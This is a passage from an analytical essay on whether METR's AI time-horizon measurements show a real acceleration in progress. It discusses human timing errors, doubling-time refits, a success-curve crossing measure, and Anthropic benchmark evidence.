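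METR's highest estimate is that random error inflates the horizons by a factor of 2.5, which would account for only 1.3 of the 3.3 spurious doublings. The other 2 would have to come from staff consistently misjudging how long the longer tasks take.

Annotators' time estimates for the easiest SWE-bench Verified issues were too low by a factor of eight, a shared error of almost this size. But METR has timed people on most of its own short tasks, so the doubt about its suite is mainly about the longest tasks.

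Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster than METR's recorded times. If experts were ten times faster at every task length, all the horizons would be ten times too long, but the acceleration would be unchanged. The acceleration would disappear only if experts were about ten times faster on long tasks and no faster on short ones, which is the tenfold error in the table. In METR's test on its own code repository, the maintainers' advantage was instead largest on the quickest issues.

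Some of the known biases understate recent progress. If every HCAST time includes three minutes of overhead, a rise in the time horizon from 5 to 320 recorded minutes is really a rise from 2 to 317, or 7.3 doublings instead of six. Leaving out failed attempts also understates progress, while overestimating the times of the longest tasks overstates it. Nobody has measured the net effect on the trend.

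### Refitting the recent trend

METR's noise correction lowered the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 by 36%. Since log₂(0.64) = −0.64, this lowers the newest end of the trend by 0.64 doublings. Any estimate of the effect on the doubling time should use horizons calculated either all before or all after METR's March 2026 fix.

Five horizons published after the fix allow a rough test. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values of 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024) and 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* takes the other three from METR's data file: 4.9 hours for Opus 4.5 (November 2025), 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

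o1 was the first of the five systems, and the others were released 8, 11, 12 and 14 months later. A least-squares line through the base-2 logarithms of their horizons rises by 0.282 doublings a month, which gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or 108 days. This estimate uses fewer systems and starts later than METR's estimate of 89 days, so it doesn't replace METR's, but it shows how much the trend responds to changes in the newest horizons.

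| Change to the horizons | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 108 days |
| Opus 4.6 lowered by 36% | 119 days |
| Newest three lowered by 36% | 133 days |
| Newest three lowered by 60% | 177 days |
| Opus 4.6 at the bottom of its interval (5.3 hours) | 131 days |
| Opus 4.6 at the top of its interval (60.6 hours) | 80 days |

Lowering only Opus 4.6's horizon by 36% lengthens the doubling time by about a tenth. This case is the closest to what METR found, since METR's correction hardly changed systems before Opus 4.5. The 60% row applies METR's most pessimistic figure to all three of the newest systems and brings the doubling time close to the long-run 196 days. That is a severe test, but it shows that errors smaller than tenfold could remove most of the recent speed-up. The recent trend line has only five points and covers about four doublings.

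The last two rows show that the choice of tasks matters at least as much as the noise correction. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 comes from resampling the tasks, and the doubling time ranges from 80 to 131 days across that interval. Lee concludes from the interval's width that nobody knows whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so there were few failures from which to estimate an upper limit on its horizon.

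Even for earlier systems, Kwa puts the usual uncertainty at about a factor of two in each direction. That is one doubling, while the noise correction is 0.64 of a doubling. He says comparisons between systems are somewhat more precise.

ErnestScribbler found that including the uncertainty in human times widened the intervals around the horizons by only 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Timing errors therefore add little to the existing uncertainty if they are independent, but can be comparable to it if they are shared.

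### Measuring where AI and human success curves cross

A proposal posted on LessWrong in January 2026 reports much faster growth with a different measure. It fits a curve of success rate against task length for METR's human contractors and for each AI system. A system's horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses the contractors', and the system succeeds more often than they did on tasks shorter than that. These horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with about seven months for METR's 50% horizons over the same period.

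The proposal writes each curve as

log odds of success = α − β × log₂(t)

where t is the recorded time in minutes. The curves cross where their log odds are equal:

log₂(t) = (α_AI − α_human) / (β_AI − β_human)

α is 2.55 and β is 0.39 for the contractors, compared with 4.1 and 0.58 for GPT-5. The formula gives 1.55/0.19 = 8.2, and 2^8.2 minutes is a little under five hours (the unrounded parameters give 4.5 hours). GPT-5's 50% horizon was only 2.3 hours, but the contractors' was even shorter, at 1.6 hours.

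The formula divides by the difference between the two curves' slopes, so it becomes unstable when the slopes are almost equal. The slope was about 0.40 for Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for the contractors. Their calculated crossing point was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years, which the author warned readers not to take literally.

The author then tested a stronger human standard. On the contractors' fitted curve, their success rate at 16 hours is only 22%. If better-motivated people would succeed 50% of the time, the human slope falls to about 0.26 and Opus 4.5's crossing point drops to 35.9 minutes. This test changes the human success rate, not the recorded times, but halving the times of the longest tasks would also change the human slope.

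For Opus 4.5, the top of the fraction is about 0.72. The next table shows how the crossing point depends on the bottom.

| Difference between the slopes | Crossing point |
|---|---|
| 0.14 | 35 minutes |
| 0.05 | 15 days |
| 0.02 | About 130,000 years |

The stronger standard moved the projected date for matching people at every task length only from early to late 2026. The projection uses a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity on a particular date. Close to that date the curve is almost vertical, so even a very large change in the crossing point corresponds to only a few months. The date depends on when the AI slopes will match the human slope, and if the human slope is flatter, the AI slopes have to flatten only slightly more to match it.

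The stability of the date therefore depends on AI slopes continuing to flatten, and the evidence that they will is weak. The author reports that the trend in slopes is noisy, with an R² of about 0.3 even among OpenAI's systems alone. A commenter objected that the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, which reflects the slope, fluctuated between 3.5 and 6.8 across 12 OpenAI systems with no clear trend. The author replied that the trend among OpenAI's later systems was statistically significant, but conceded that the trend across all companies was significant only with Opus 4.5 included.

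A system's curve can also flatten without progress, because the system fails more easy tasks or because the task times contain random error. Opus 4.5 was slightly less reliable on short tasks than earlier systems, which helped bring its slope close to the human one. The human curve is itself flawed, since it includes people who gave up early and the longest crossing points lie far beyond any task the participants tried. The question behind the measure is useful, but the measure's growth rate is poor evidence of an acceleration because it depends so heavily on the human data.

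### Evidence that doesn't depend on human times

A better check is whether progress also sped up on a scale that depends less on human times. Nguyen and Fithian estimated AI abilities on such a scale, and after a linear rescaling they almost exactly match METR's log horizons. A linear rescaling can't turn steady growth into accelerating growth, so if METR's log horizons rise faster after 2024, the abilities must too. This makes it unlikely that a few mistimed tasks created the speed-up.

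It doesn't confirm the 89-day doubling time, which still depends on human task times. Nguyen and Fithian's flexible model gives systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes similar success rates at every task length. On that model's scale, a small improvement in ability was enough to raise a system's horizon from 4 to 15 minutes, which is almost two doublings. A doubling time that starts in this range is a poor measure of how fast ability was growing.

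METR also examined progress at Anthropic using the company's own index of benchmark results. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as it had since March 2024 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

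METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the assessment. Naam adds that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading companies, and that catching up would not speed up the frontier. The comparison period, from March 2024 to October 2025, also covers most of the fast growth on TH1.1. If the index is right, it therefore points to a further acceleration at one company rather than confirming the one METR measured in its task suite.
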